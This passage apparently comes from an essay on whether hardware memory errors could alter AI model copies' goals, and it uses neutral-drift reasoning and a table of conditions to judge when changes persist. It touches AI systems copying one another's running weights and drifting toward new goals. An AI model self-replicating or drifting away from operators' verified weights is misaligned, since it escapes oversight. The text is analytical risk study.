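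Subtle changes are harder to remove. Meta reports that large deviations in a model's output are easier to detect, while smaller ones require extensive debugging. Bautista-Gomez and colleagues calculated that taking a machine out of use for 30 days whenever it had an unusual number of errors would have cut almost 4,800 errors to 65. But seven errors corrupted more than three bits of a memory word, which ordinary error correction could have missed. These occurred in machines with no other errors, so nothing would have prompted anyone to remove those machines.

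A change with no effect on copying can still spread by luck. In a steady population of N copies, a new neutral change has a 1 in N chance of eventually taking over. Larger populations produce more changes, but each has a smaller chance, so N cancels out:

takeovers per year = N × changes per copy per year × 1/N = changes per copy per year

If each line of copies picks up one inherited error a year, and each error has a 1 in 10^8 chance of producing a new goal, a new goal that didn't affect copying would take over the population about once in 100 million years. In the meantime, a large population would contain many isolated copies with new goals.

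What happens to a population therefore depends on whether copies inherit errors and how those errors affect copying:

| Conditions | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Copies regularly reload from a verified master | Altered copies are isolated and temporary |
| Copies inherit errors, and altered copies do visibly worse | Operators remove most altered copies, and the population stays much the same |
| Copies inherit errors, but the change doesn't affect copying | Isolated cases persist, and a change very occasionally takes over by luck |
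| Copies inherit errors, and each step makes copying more likely | Changes build up toward whatever gets copied |

Companies normally load each running copy of a model from a stored file, so a memory error in one copy doesn't pass to the others. Changes from hardware errors would build up only if AI systems copied one another's running weights for many generations without returning to the original. Deliberate selection can work much faster because the people running it can make thousands of altered copies in a day instead of waiting for memory errors.
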